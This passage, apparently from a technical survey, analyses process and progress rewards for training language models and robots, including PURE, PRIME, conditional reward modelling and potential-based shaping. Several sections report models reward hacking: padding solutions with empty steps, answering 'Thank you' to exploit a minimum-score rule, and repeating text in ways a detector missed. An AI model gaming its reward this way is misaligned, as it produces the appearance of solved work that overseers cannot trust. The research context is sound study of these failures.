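The method depends on the algorithm judging each line by its return, which includes only rewards from that line onwards. The method subtracts the score of line 3 from the reward for line 2, which is not part of line 3's return, so line 3 keeps its full score. An algorithm that used only immediate rewards would wrongly reward line 1 for coming before a mistake and penalise line 2 for coming before a correction.

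The cancellation also limits the damage from a bad score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the process scores could add at most 1 to the return of any step, while a correct answer added 5. The model could no longer collect the 142 or more points it had received for empty steps.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, kept the raw scores but stopped adding them up. When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they often rate each solution by its lowest-scoring step, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Their method, PURE, applies this rule during training. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one has a return equal to that lowest score, and every later step has a return of 0.

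They illustrate the difference with a wrong solution in nine steps. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with some errors. Adding up the scores from each step to the end gives 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the planning steps, but a negative number for each of the other six. Training on these sums makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to solve anything. Under a strict minimum rule, the worst score is −0.70 at step seven, so the first seven steps all have a return of −0.70. (PURE uses a softened version, which gives most of the weight to the lowest scores.)

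The process reward model had learned from PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged the correctness of individual steps. Even so, when Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on summed rewards, the training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum form, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%.

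However, the model began to exploit the minimum form too. At about training step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. A process reward model scores text from left to right, so it doesn't penalize a harmless first line even if no solution follows. Under the minimum rule, a further step can lower a solution's value but never raise it, so the rule favors very short solutions, whereas summing had favored overly long ones.

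Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on process scores alone. To remedy it, they gave the training program the correct answers to a random 800 of their roughly 8,000 training problems. On those 800, the model earned an extra reward of 1 for a correct answer. On the rest, it earned only process rewards.

Training with this mixture was as stable as training with every answer checked, and average accuracy was higher. The table shows the average accuracy (%) on the five benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run.

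| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Process scores only (minimum form) | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Checked answers only, all problems | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Process scores, with a tenth of answers checked | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Almost all of the 5-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where the mixture solved 33 of 40 competition problems and the model trained on checked answers solved 24. The lead averages 0.6 points on the other four benchmarks. Using the best checkpoint also favors a method whose training later breaks down. Still, the mixture scored higher with all three models and needed only a tenth of the answers.

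The checked answers helped only with the minimum form. A run that used the same 800 answers with summed scores also collapsed at step 25.

The minimum rule gives no credit for recovering from an error. In the counting problem, the false total in line 2 would be the worst step, so lines 1 and 2 would both receive its low score as their return, and the correction in line 3 would receive a return of 0. Training this way does little to encourage a model to try a doubtful approach and then check it, unless a reward for the final answer makes up for the penalty.

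### Charging for errors and paying for nothing

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, combine an upper limit with a genuine difference of potentials. Their method, conditional reward modelling, trains a network to predict h(t), the probability that step t makes the correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The estimated probability that the solution is still on track after t steps is then

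S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

They use log S(t) as the potential. Without discounting, its change at each step is log(1 − h(t)), which is never positive.

Suppose the network gives three steps error probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.05. The rewards are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.05. They add up to −0.85, which is the logarithm of the final S (0.43). Adding empty steps, even a hundred of them, can't raise this total.

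Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of step reward and no checked answers. With ordinary process scores, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the model filled its answers with repeated phrases. With conditional reward modelling, these problems did not occur, and the model averaged 48.5% over six mathematics benchmarks. A model trained only on checked answers averaged 43.7%, and combining the two rewards gave 49.7%.

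Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so these averages are noisy. On one of them, AIME 2024, adding checked answers lowered the number of correct solutions from 13 to 10. The results still suggest that a bounded step reward can be useful for problems without known answers.

S(t) can fall but never rise, so it can't represent the recovery in line 3 of the counting problem, where the chance of success rises from 0.30 to 0.70. By definition, an error that the model later corrects never made the answer unreachable, so the network has to predict at the point of the error whether the model will correct it. In practice, training didn't seem to discourage checking, since phrases such as "let's check" became more common as accuracy rose.

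Zhang and colleagues appeal to the invariance theorem, but it offers no protection in the runs without checked answers, because those runs have no task reward to preserve. The step rewards sum to log S for the finished solution, so the model learns to maximise the network's score for that solution.

### The case for outcome rewards alone

If step rewards need a cap and a supply of checked answers to be safe, designers could drop the step rewards and use only the checked answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so for its reasoning models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described using fixed rules instead of learned rewards wherever possible, because rules are harder to exploit. Such a rule might compare a boxed final answer with the reference answer, or run a program against test cases.

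*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) went further and rejected all neural reward models, whether they scored steps or outcomes, for training DeepSeek-R1-Zero on reasoning tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. The paper's reason was that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. R1-Zero received rewards only for accuracy and for putting its reasoning in the required format.

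DeepSeek had also tried process reward models early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, lists the reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned process reward leads to reward hacking.
- The reward model needs retraining, which complicates the whole system.

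The difficulty of judging correctness matters less for a true progress signal. Measuring how a step changes the chance of success doesn't require deciding whether the step is correct, and even a false step can count as progress if it rules out a tempting approach. But estimating that change by sampling takes a lot of compute, and using a learned estimate to reduce the compute brings back the risk of reward hacking.

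The small gains that Gao and colleagues found also support DeepSeek's choice. If the success reward provides most of the improvement, a designer with plenty of checkable problems may reasonably decide that a second model isn't worth the trouble.

Outcome rewards also have limits. Someone has to supply the answers, which is expensive or impossible for much reasoning outside mathematics and code. Checking only the final answer can also miss serious faults in the rest of the text.

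Cheng and colleagues found an example when they doubled the process rewards in one of their mixed runs. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive solutions passed the answer check and earned the full reward for success. Training collapsed by step 365. The researchers tried giving no success reward to solutions that their program detected as repetitive, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed. The run shows that a solution with a correct final answer can still be bad training data, though it isn't a clean test of outcome rewards alone because the process rewards may have contributed to the collapse.

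### Updating the step scores during training

Another reply to DeepSeek is that the danger comes from leaving the reward model fixed while the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model throughout training with a method called PRIME. Labelling new steps in every round would be too expensive, so the reward model learns only from final outcomes.

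The method builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed how a model trained to judge whole solutions can also score their parts. Each token's reward is

β log(π_φ(token) / π_ref(token)),

where π_φ is the reward model, itself a language model, and π_ref is a fixed reference copy. Oh and colleagues later used the same kind of log-ratio, but they took it from the trained policy. PRIME trains a separate network so that the sum of the token rewards predicts whether the solution is correct. The running sum acts as a value estimate, and each token's reward is the change in it, which makes this a progress signal.

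For example, with β = 0.05, a token earns 0.035 if the reward model assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does. The sum of the rewards over a whole solution is the predicted log-odds of success, so a sum of 2 means a predicted chance of about 88%. Neither the token rewards nor their sum has a fixed upper limit. PRIME relies on frequent correction to prevent exploitation.

In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. The results train both the policy and the reward model. The reward model starts out identical to the reference model, so every token initially earns 0. Cui and colleagues compared this reward model, which is updated every round, with one they had trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples and then left fixed. The fixed model was good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones at first, but it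 got steadily worse as the policy changed. The updated model got better, and the policy trained with it reached higher accuracy.

After 240 steps, PRIME's policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained on outcomes alone. It reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), so it needed about half the time to do so. This addresses DeepSeek's complaint about retraining, at least for a model with 7 billion parameters.

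It is less clear that the benefit comes from crediting the right tokens. Cui and colleagues also tried using the running sum only as a baseline, subtracting its value before each token from the outcome reward. This did much worse than using the changes as rewards. But without discounting, the changes from a given token to the end add up to the final sum minus the sum before that token. The two versions therefore differ only by the final sum, a learned judgement of the whole solution that is the same for every token. Adding this judgement explains the better result in this comparison, which is surprising because Gao and colleagues had found such a judgement useless when the answers were available.

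Later comparisons by other groups also found a smaller advantage. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model with PRIME, it averaged 44.5% on their six benchmarks, less than a point above their outcome-only model. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the published PRIME model scored 48.9%, against 48.3% for their own model trained on checked answers. Neither comparison is decisive, because both groups were presenting competing methods and the published PRIME model had different training data.

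PRIME makes outcome training faster, but its reward model needs an outcome for every solution it learns from. So unlike PURE and conditional reward modelling, it doesn't help with problems that have no checkable answers.

DeepSeek made its decision in January 2025, and researchers have since continued to work on the faults it cited. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge a process reward model by how well a policy learns from it. Experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that a policy can learn poorly from a model that is good at choosing among finished solutions.

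## What progress rewards add up to over an episode

Shaping, provers and Delta all build a reward from the difference between two estimates, but they train agents towards different goals because what remains when the differences are added up is not the same. What remains depends on the discount, the value of the last state, and how much of the sum the training algorithm credits to each step.

### The last estimate is the whole objective

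Suppose progress is the only reward and γ = 1. As in the counting problem, the rewards of an episode then sum to V(end) − V(start). The agent can't change V(start), so training pushes up only V(end). Errors in the estimates between the start and the end cancel. For example, if the estimate after line 2 of a solution is 0.30 too high, the reward for line 2 is 0.30 too high and the reward for line 3 is 0.30 too low.

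If a trusted check sets V(end) to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the total is the outcome minus a constant, so training on progress alone has the same goal as training on an outcome reward. If a network supplies V(end), the goal is a high score from the network. In the counting problem, if the network gives 0.95 to a finished solution with the wrong answer 53, that solution gets a total reward of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, only slightly less than the 0.60 for the right answer.

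The last estimate can also be wrong when the task is unfinished. For example, a robot might be holding a plug just above a socket with one step left. The model, which isn't given the time remaining, estimates a 0.90 chance of success. If the robot tries to insert the plug, half the time it succeeds and the estimate rises to 1, and otherwise the plug falls and the estimate drops to 0.20. Trying therefore earns 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.70 = −0.30 on average, while holding still earns 0, so the robot learns to hold still unless its attempts succeed more than 87.5% of the time. A correct final estimate would prevent this, because the chance of success is 0 once time has run out on an unfinished task, and holding still would earn −0.90.

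### When plain differences meet a discount

Most training algorithms discount later rewards. Tan and colleagues work out what happens when a designer leaves γ out of the progress reward and pays the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Each state's potential enters the return twice. The agent receives it on arriving in the state, with weight γ^(t−1), and gives it back on leaving, with weight γ^t. Since γ is below 1, the agent gives back less than it received. Over an episode of T steps, the return is

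−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t) + γ^(T−1) Φ(s_T),

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. Tan and colleagues then let T grow without limit, so the last term vanishes and the middle one remains. They conclude that the agent is better off reaching a state with high estimated progress and staying there than completing the task, and they call this the "semantic trap".

The formula is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. The weights on the states after the first add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of their potentials, minus the starting potential. The last state has a weight of γ^(T−1), the same as if the agent stayed in it forever. An episode that ends in success therefore has the same return as if the agent then stayed at a potential of 1 forever. An agent that waits at a potential of 0.90 gets no reward while it waits, and it still gets another 0.10, discounted for the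 delay, when it finishes.

The main danger is that a plan that quickly reaches a dead end can earn more than a slower plan that succeeds, because the average gives extra weight to early states. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the potential starts at 0. A robot that jams a plug into the socket at an angle raises the potential to 0.90 in one step and earns 0.90, but can no longer succeed. Aligning the plug carefully leads to success in five steps that each add 0.20 to the potential. That plan earns 0.20 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) = 0.82, so the reward favors jamming the plug.

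| Reward | Jump to 0.90, then stuck | Success in five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain differences, γ = 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Plain differences, γ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Discounted differences, γ = 0.9, potential of 0 at success | 0 | 0 |
| Task reward alone, γ = 0.9 | 0 | 0.66 |

With the discounted form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the jump earns 0.81, but every step of waiting afterwards loses 0.09, for a discounted total loss of 0.81. The careful plan earns 0.52 over its first four steps and loses 0.52 at the finish. Both plans total 0, so the task reward determines which is better.

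With γ = 0.99, a more usual setting, a five-step success earns 0.98 under plain differences, more than the dead end's 0.90. But robots often take hundreds of steps. A steady success that takes 23 steps or more earns less than the dead end, and one that takes 300 steps earns only 0.32. Adding the task reward to plain differences does not reliably fix this. With γ = 0.9, it raises the five-step success to 1.48, but a steady success in 20 steps would still earn only 0.57 in total.

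Tan and colleagues tested the discounted form on three real-robot tasks. The success rate was 85.0% with it and 41.3% without it, and they report that the robots without it stagnated in "good-enough" states. Either a fast dead end or a risky last step like the one with the plug, which plain differences discourage at any discount, could cause this. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes. On a set of eight real tasks, robots trained on a success reward alone averaged 68.0%, which suggests that a badly formed progress reward can be worse than none, although the sets of tasks differ.

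Even the correct form preserves the task reward's flaws. Tan and colleagues gave the task reward whenever the model's own progress estimate reached 0.95, so that robots could train without a person watching. The invariance theorem then preserves the goal of reaching 0.95, which is not quite the goal of completing the task. A near miss that passes the threshold receives the full task reward. In a test on 180 recorded attempts, the model classified the result correctly in 167, compared with 151 for GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025. General-purpose models often classified near misses as successes.

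### How an episode ends

The invariance proof assumes that the episode never ends. When an episode stops after T steps, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains, which rewards the agent for ending in a state with a high estimate and for getting there early. To remove this term, Müller and Kudenko adopt the condition from Grześ (2017) that every terminal state must have a potential of zero in tasks with finite episodes.

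If the final potential isn't set to zero, a failed episode can earn more than a successful one. Suppose a cup rolls off the table after two steps, which ends the episode, and the model assigns the last image a potential of 0.80. With γ = 0.9, the failure earns 0.81 × 0.80 = 0.65 from that potential. A success after twelve steps earns 0.31 from the task reward and another 0.28 if the finished state has a potential of 1, for a total of about 0.60. With both final potentials set to zero, the failure earns 0 and the success earns 0.31.

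The condition gives a completed task the same potential as a broken cup, so the last step of a successful attempt removes the credit for all the progress before it. The task reward has to outweigh that loss, which is why Müller and Kudenko cap their potential. The condition matters because episodes can end in ways other than success. If they couldn't, any fixed positive potential for the finished state would be harmless, because it would only enlarge the reward for success.

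The most common of these is a time limit, and how to handle it depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If a robot really has only 200 steps, running out of time is a failure like any other, and the final potential should be zero. For the robot with the plug, the last step then gives a progress reward of −0.90 whether the robot holds still or attempts the task, and only an attempt can earn the task reward. The agent also needs to know how much time is left, since the same view of the plug is worth more with 100 steps to go than with one. A language model that reaches its length limit before answering is in the same position.

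Other time limits exist only so that a person can reset the scene or the computer can start a new batch. The task itself would have continued, so the learning algorithm should add its estimate of the future return from the last state. Shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential, so this estimate already includes −Φ(s_T), which cancels the +Φ(s_T) in the last shaping reward. Setting the last potential to zero here would remove the +Φ(s_T) but leave the −Φ(s_T). An attempt interrupted at a potential of 0.80 would then lose 0.80, before discounting, and the penalty would grow with progress. Keeping the potential but leaving out the future return is also a mistake, because it rewards the agent for whatever state it is in when time runs out.

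### Credit for the whole future or for one step

A policy-gradient algorithm normally credits each step with all the rewards that come after it. Under that rule, a prover's progress has no effect on which steps the model learns to prefer. The following derivation uses the definitions of Setlur and colleagues, but they do not present the result in this form.

A language model in state s writes step a and then finishes the solution under its own policy π. It receives the outcome reward plus α times the progress of a prover μ at every step. There is no discount, and each step fully determines the next state. From s onwards, the prover's progress sums to V^μ(end) − V^μ(s). Once the solution is finished, the prover has nothing left to write, so V^μ(end) is the outcome itself, whichever prover it is. The average outcome after step a is Q^π(s, a), so the expected credit for the step is

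Q^π(s, a) + α[Q^π(s, a) − V^μ(s)] = (1 + α)Q^π(s, a) − αV^μ(s).

The last term is the same for every step the model could take from s, which leaves outcome training with a larger update. This is consistent with a lemma in Setlur and colleagues' appendix. By that lemma, the sum of one policy's advantages over the states another policy visits equals the difference between the two policies' values, which here is V^π(s) − V^μ(s).

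Setlur and colleagues avoid the cancellation with their one-step credit. Their objective adds up the prover's advantages over states visited by the previous version of the policy. It treats those states as fixed, so a step gets no credit for later progress.

The training details in Appendix E of their paper confirm this. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each step's credit to reduce noise, and the baseline network predicts the average of Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a) in each state. If the algorithm also summed later progress, the matching baseline would be (1 + α)V^π(s) − αV^μ(s). The weight α was 5.0 for the 2B model and 3.0 for the 9B model, so summing would only have made the outcome updates six and four times larger, respectively.

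The earlier choice between a sound line and a faulty one shows the difference. The base policy succeeds 70% of the time after the sound line and 30% after the faulty one. The prover succeeds 90% of the time after the sound line, 10% after the faulty one, and 70% from the state before either line. The table uses α = 1.

| Credit for a line | Sound line | Faulty line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
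| Outcome plus all later progress | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Outcome plus the line's own progress | 0.90 | −0.30 | 1.20 |

In the second row, the gap is twice the outcome gap, whichever prover is used. In the third row, the gap depends on the prover, which can help or hurt training. This is why the earlier prover, which ranked the two lines in the wrong order, could train the model to write the faulty line.

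One-step credit therefore lacks the guarantee that makes shaping safe. With α = 5, a step that leaves the base policy with a 0.60 chance of success and gains 0.07 under the prover scores 0.95. A step that leaves it with a 0.90 chance and gains nothing under the prover scores 0.90, so the update favours the first step even though it leaves the base policy less likely to succeed. That may be useful early in training, when the base policy's chances are a poor guide to what it could learn to do, but no theorem ensures that the preference disappears later.

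Delta, the method of Gao and colleagues, belongs with one-step credit, even though its rewards telescope. For every step but the last, the return under Delta includes the score after that step. The step's own progress is the same score minus the score before the step, which the step can't affect. In the counting problem, Delta therefore separates the false total in line 2 from a sound line by 0.45, the same as the gap between their progress values (−0.30 and +0.15).

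Telescoping alone therefore doesn't make a reward safe in the sense of the invariance theorem.

When the rewards are plain differences in potential and the return is discounted, the result falls between summed and one-step credit. The return is then a weighted average of the later potentials minus the current potential. With γ = 1, all the weight is on the last state, which gives summed credit. With γ = 0, it is all on the next state, which gives one-step credit. A discount that the designer overlooks therefore moves training part of the way towards the one-step credit that Setlur and colleagues chose deliberately.

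### Grana: plain differences and no outcome term

These distinctions matter for current systems, some of which still use plain differences. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to estimate a robot's progress through a list of subtasks. The model identifies the current subtask and estimates how much of it is done. If six of nine subtasks are complete and the seventh is half done, progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If the robot then drops the screw it was inserting, progress falls to 6/9, or 0.67, because the earlier subtasks still count.

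To train a robot policy, Cao and colleagues reward each sequence of 20 actions with the discounted sum of its plain progress differences, using γ = 0.997 and no separate reward for success. If the same discount applies over a whole attempt, one that progresses steadily to success in 300 steps earns 0.66. An attempt that jumps immediately to a dead end at 0.70 progress would earn more.

The lack of an outcome term matters even without a discount, because the objective is then just the last estimate, which here measures the share of the work done. One of the test tasks, moving a tube from a box to a rack, has three subtasks. A policy that always completes two of them and never the third would earn 0.67. A policy that completes all three in 60% of attempts, and none in the rest, would earn 0.60, even though it is the only one of the two that ever finishes the task.

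Cao and colleagues trained policies on 45 to 50 recorded attempts per task, without further practice on the robot. The policy trained on Grana's estimates inserted a star-shaped piece in 13 of 20 trials and moved the tube in 8 of 12. With the best competing reward source, the counts were 10 of 20 and 5 of 12. This comparison suggests that better estimates help. All the reward sources used the same plain-difference formula, so it doesn't test that formula against the discounted form. Training on recordings also limits the danger, because the robot can't try new ways of exploiting the reward during training.

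Cao and colleagues also use the estimates in a way that avoids the summing problem. They train the robot to imitate recorded actions, weighting each action 1, 0.5 or 0 according to how much progress changed during it. In one round on two long assembly tasks, all the new training data came from successful attempts, 12 per task, so they could not use outcomes to tell useful actions from wasted ones. The policy trained with weights completed a toy airplane in 9 of 12 trials and a toy car in 8, compared with 6 and 5 for unweighted imitation. With so few trials, these differences are only suggestive.

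### ARS: progress as a filter for training data

*ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses selection for all its policy training. A general-purpose model, rather than a specially trained reward model, proposes a timeline of events from a recording, such as a successful grasp or a dropped object. In a separate context, the same model checks each event against the video and then draws a progress curve.

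The method cuts each recording into short sequences of actions and computes the change in progress over each one. In the simplest version, the robot imitates only the sequences with a positive change. Hu and colleagues chose this approach partly so that errors from an extra value network wouldn't affect the comparison. The training doesn't use a return, so there is no discount or final potential to choose.

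The filter keeps rises in value and ignores falls, like the gains-only reward that made the bicycle circle. But the robot copies the actions that the filter keeps, and is not trained to collect as many rises as possible. If it drops a cup and picks it up again, the filter discards the drop and keeps the recovery, so training does not teach it to drop cups.

In a simulated test, Hu and colleagues started with 4,096 recordings of long tasks, a little over half of them successful. Imitating all the recordings gave a success rate of 44.2%, while imitating only the sequences that ARS selected gave 57.9%. The best competing estimator kept 68% of the data, close to the 67% that ARS kept, but reached only 47.6%, so the gain came from which sequences ARS kept. Imitating every action in the successful recordings gave 52.6%. When ARS also knew which recordings had succeeded, the rate rose to 62.2%,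 which indicates that outcomes and progress both contribute.

Hu and colleagues also trained a real robot to fasten three screws on the back of a washing machine, and tested each policy 200 times. Training on demonstrations alone gave a success rate of 58.0%. Adding all the robot's recorded attempts lowered it to 50.5%, while adding only the selected parts raised it to 72.0%, or to 81.5% when the model was given three example images. Each policy came from a single training run. For this task, they kept the 30% of sequences with the largest gains at each stage, because a single ranking across all stages could favour those in which progress changes quickly.

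Filtering still depends on accurate progress estimates. Like one-step credit, it scores each sequence by its own change in estimated progress, so a false rise puts a bad action into the training data. Estimates that are too coarse make the filter discard good data. Two of the competing models often repeated the same progress value from one moment to the next, so the filter kept less than 14% of the data, and the resulting policies did worse than policies trained to imitate all of it.

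## What happens when the value estimates are wrong

If the model wrongly estimates that a bad action made progress, that action can receive a reward or end up in the training data. Depending on the kind of error, such mistakes can average out, slow the training or teach the agent something harmful.

### Bias, noise and errors the agent can find

A constant bias cancels when the earlier value estimate is subtracted from the later one. If a model rates every state 0.10 too high, it estimates a rise from 0.40 to 0.60 as a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, and the progress is still +0.20. The bias affects the reward only where a trusted check replaces the last estimate, and there it lowers the reward by 0.10 whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

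When two value estimates have independent errors, their difference has a larger error than either estimate. Suppose a step makes true progress of 0.02, and the estimates before and after it each have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error of the difference has a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071, more than three times the progress, so the measured change has the right sign only about 61% of the time. If we compare two states further apart, with a true gap of 0.10 and the same errors, the sign is right about 92% of the time. Scoring longer stretches of work is therefore more reliable, but it gives less information about any single step.

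The two errors are rarely independent, because the same network estimates the values of two nearly identical situations. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, most of the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, as a constant bias would, and the estimated sign of the 0.02 step is right about 81% of the time.

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a learned model ranks two states correctly. They trained a small network to turn two camera images and a written goal into a score, using pairs of states from simulated tasks, where the simulator can compute the true reward. On new recordings, the network ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 of the full range. Independent errors of 0.05 in each score would also give 80% accuracy at a difference of 0.06.

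The model's accuracy fell again when the true rewards differed by more than 0.7, whereas with such errors it would have approached 100% at a difference of 0.20 and stayed there. Krack and colleagues attribute the fall to moments such as an object slipping from the gripper, when the reward drops sharply but the image barely changes. The model makes the same mistake whenever the situation recurs, so the error isn't noise.

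Errors that recur are more dangerous than errors that vary, because averaging over many attempts doesn't remove them. If the error in the 0.02 step were different on every attempt, the average over about 34 attempts would have the right sign 95% of the time. But a trained network normally gives the same number for the same image, so the error repeats. Suppose an agent can choose among ten useless actions that lead to ten different states, and the value estimate for each state has its own fixed error, typically about 0.05. The action that leads to the most overrated state earns about +0.08 on average, four times the reward for a real step of 0.02, and training makes that action more common. The language model that collected reward for empty steps had found errors of this kind.

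### Why rank correlation can hide missed setbacks

The usual test compares the order of a model's scores with the order of the video frames, and a perfect match gives a rank correlation of 1. Across seven datasets, Tan and colleagues report average correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 for their largest model and 0.24 to 0.33 for VLAC, depending on how densely they sampled the frames.

When the score is rank correlation with time, a model that correctly lowers its estimate after a setback in a successful video can score less than one that only tracks elapsed time, which would score 1. Suppose a robot drops a cup and picks it up again before finishing, and the true values of ten evenly spaced frames are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.15, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00. A model that reproduces these values perfectly scores 0.85, while a model whose estimates rise steadily despite the drop scores 1.

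Krack and colleagues show a less artificial case. In a simulated run, an expert controller closing a door first moves the hand away from its target. Their model's score falls during this detour and peaks only when the door closes. A model trained on the order of the frames would learn to reward the detour, and the usual test would rate it higher for doing so.

The test also tends to use the easiest recordings. Krack and colleagues compared predicted with true rewards on both expert behaviour and random behaviour, which is how a robot learning from scratch begins. The rank correlations were much lower on the random runs, even though the training data included both kinds.

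On closing a drawer, a task the model had never seen, the rank correlation on expert runs was still 0.72. But the model ranked only 51% of pairs from the mixed data correctly, about what chance would give. Krack and colleagues blame much of this on the task's nearly all-or-nothing true reward. Even so, testing only the expert runs would not have revealed the problem.

A better test includes failures. Tan and colleagues' 180 recordings were split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. Their model classified 167 correctly with several cameras and 151 with one. VLAC classified 61 correctly, when random guessing would average 60. The comparison may put VLAC at a disadvantage, because fixed thresholds turned each progress curve into a label and may not suit every model's scale.

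Correct labels for whole attempts don't show that a model reacts at the right moment. To test the timing, someone has to cause a setback or mark when one happens. In one demonstration by Tan and colleagues, a person moved the target board while the robot was inserting a block. The estimated progress fell sharply when the robot missed and rose again as it realigned the block. This is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from a single run.

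### Ignoring estimates that disagree

A policy is especially likely to find overestimates in unfamiliar states, where no training data has corrected the model. Tan and colleagues try to detect these states by comparing two of their three estimates, the forward estimate, measured from the start of the task, and the backward estimate, measured from the goal. The two tend to agree except in unfamiliar states.

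Let d be the gap between the two estimates divided by their mean. The method gives the current reading a weight of

w = exp(−αd²),

where α sets how strongly disagreement counts. It then updates its running estimate of progress:

new Φ = old Φ + (w/2) × [(mean − old Φ) + latest step],

where the latest step is the change that the model predicts from the previous images. With w = 1, this averages the mean of the two estimates with the step-by-step estimate. With w = 0, the running estimate doesn't move.

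Suppose the running estimate is 0.50 and the robot enters an unfamiliar state. The forward estimate is 0.90, the backward estimate is 0.30, and the latest step of +0.20 gives a third estimate of 0.70. A plain average of the three would be 0.63, which would reward the robot for the move. Here d is 1, so with α = 20, the value Tan and colleagues list for their simulated experiments, w is almost 0. The running estimate therefore stays at 0.50, and the robot receives no reward.

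Because the gap is divided by the mean, the same disagreement counts for more early in a task. With α = 20, the weights for a gap of 0.10 are:

| Stage | Forward estimate | Backward estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Tan and colleagues chose this because they consider precise guidance critical at the start. But this choice makes the check most lenient near the end, where a false estimate above 0.95 would trigger the full task reward.

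The check also suppresses drops in the value estimate. If a robot knocks a cup into a position unlike any in the model's training data, the estimate stays the same, and the robot isn't penalized until the scene resembles the training data again. Agreement between the two readings doesn't prove that an estimate is right, since both come from the same network and can share an error.

The policy results are good, at least on real robots. Over eight real-robot tasks, the average success rate was 95.2% with the progress reward, 68.0% with a success reward alone and 9.8% from imitating 50 demonstrations. Over ten simulated tasks, the progress reward made little difference to final success (81.0% against 79.9%), but the robots needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to reach most of that success rate. During the real-robot training, a person corrected unsafe actions, which gave the robots less freedom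 to exploit errors in the value estimates.

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of removing several parts of the system on three real tasks, but they did not remove the consistency check, which they describe as optional. Combining estimates with different weaknesses helped, as the success rate fell from 85.0% to 70.0% with only the step-by-step estimate, 65.7% with only the forward estimate, and 62.5% with only the backward estimate.

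The rate was 63.2% without the single demonstration that adapts the model to each new task. Tan and colleagues report that the unadapted model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalized good ones, which is direct evidence that rewards with the wrong sign in unfamiliar situations damage training.

### Pushing down estimates on the agent's own states

Another approach is to keep training the reward model on what the agent does. In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on expert videos to predict how far along the current image is between a starting image and a goal image. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The reward is the mean minus 0.4 times the entropy, a measure of spread, so doubling the standard deviation lowers the reward by about 0.28.

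While the agent practises, the method also trains the network on the agent's images, with a target of 0.9 times the network's current prediction. Ayalew and colleagues call this push-back. If the network predicts 0.80 for an image from the agent, the new target is 0.72, and repeated updates lower it further. The network also continues to train on expert images with their original labels, which pulls the predictions for those images back up.

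The balance between the two depends on who visits a state more. Suppose a share e of the training examples for some view come from experts, with label p, and the rest come from the agent. If all examples count equally, the prediction settles at

ep / (0.1 + 0.9e).

If half the examples come from experts, the prediction is 0.91p, so the method barely changes it. If a tenth come from experts, the prediction is 0.53p, and for a view that only the agent produces, it is 0. The method thus removes the reward for strange states without anyone labeling them as failures.

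The same formula suggests that push-back can reduce the reward for correct behavior. Once an agent has learned the task, its own records fill with images of success, which lowers the expert share for those images and therefore the reward. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that something like this happened on the simulated task of reaching a target position. The agent had a high success rate after only 10% of the training, but its return then declined. The decline was smaller without push-back.

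On the other simulated tasks, push-back mostly helped. Ayalew and colleagues trained agents on six tasks, with five runs each, using only the network's reward. Push-back helped most with opening a door and using a hammer. Without it, the method still beat all three competing methods on opening a drawer and reaching a target.

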